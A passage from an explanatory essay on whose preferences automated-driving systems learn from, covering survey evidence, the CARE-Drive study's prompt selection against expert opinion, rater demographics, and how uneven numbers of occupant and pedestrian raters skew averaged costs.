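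The temptation is much smaller than in the surveys, though, and people may resist it. Most of Landolfi and Dragan's participants preferred to ride in the car that fitted in with the traffic around it. A law requiring cars to ease off would also burden passengers far less than one requiring cars to sacrifice them, so the opposition that Bonnefon and colleagues found is a poor guide to how people would react. The surveys date from 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in an automated car, and Bonnefon and colleagues caution that attitudes might change.

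### Whose judgements the cars learn from

Applying any of these rules requires knowing what each group wants, but that information seldom comes from pedestrians. The table shows who provided the judgements in several of the systems and experiments.

| Work | Who or what judged | Role |
|---|---|---|
| MAVERIC | 24 people in a moving simulator | Passengers |
| Schwager and colleagues' speed controller | 43 regular users of driver assistance | Supervising drivers |
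| *Drive My Way*, for spoken instructions | GPT-5, with experts reviewing its proposals | Outside the scene |
| DriveDPO | A formula in a simulator | Outside the scene |
| Colley and colleagues | 37 people crossing a virtual road | Pedestrians |

Only Colley and colleagues' system learned from pedestrians, and it adjusted the car's signals, not its driving.

Other systems learn from people who were neither in the car nor near it. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) report in *CARE-Drive* that some driving models train on explanations that people wrote after watching recorded drives. These people can suggest a plausible reason for what the driver did, but they may not know the real one, and they can't say how the driving felt to anyone in the scene.

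*CARE-Drive* also shows how a few experts' opinions can become the standard for an AI model. The study gave three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, a picture and description of the car behind the cyclist. In some runs the models also received the 13 categories of reasons from the expert interviews. The team took overtaking as the correct answer when the road was clear, on the grounds that a clear majority of the experts had recommended it. They then chose the model and prompt style that produced this answer most often over 30 runs.

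That majority may be weaker than it sounds. In their 2025 paper on the interviews, Suryana and colleagues report opinions on what the car should do from only about seven of the 18 experts, six of whom favoured overtaking.

The chosen model overtook more often when the reasons were listed, when an oncoming car was further away, or when another vehicle was waiting behind. It overtook less often when the passenger was in a hurry, which is probably not what a hurried passenger would want. Because the team had selected the prompt for its agreement with the experts, that agreement is weak evidence that the model weighs reasons as they do. If a company used such a model to label preference data, its cars could learn to give urgency a weight that no passenger or cyclist had endorsed.

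Ratings also depend on who the human raters are. Bonnefon and colleagues recruited theirs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They found that younger people and men were consistently more enthusiastic about self-driving cars, so they adjusted their analysis for age and sex. A company that trained its cars on ratings from young men, without adjusting for this, might overestimate how relaxed the public is about automated driving.

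The mix of roles among the raters can even set the weights by accident. Suppose a company collects 100 ratings of the three options at the crosswalk, 90 from people who rode in the car and 10 from people who stood at the kerb, and averages them. The average costs are 0.6 for keeping its speed, 2 for easing off and 4.5 for stopping, so the car keeps its speed. The company has given occupants nine times the weight of pedestrians just because occupants were easier to recruit. It could instead average each group's ratings separately, combine the two averages with a weight it chose deliberately, and publish that weight along with the number of people it asked in each role.
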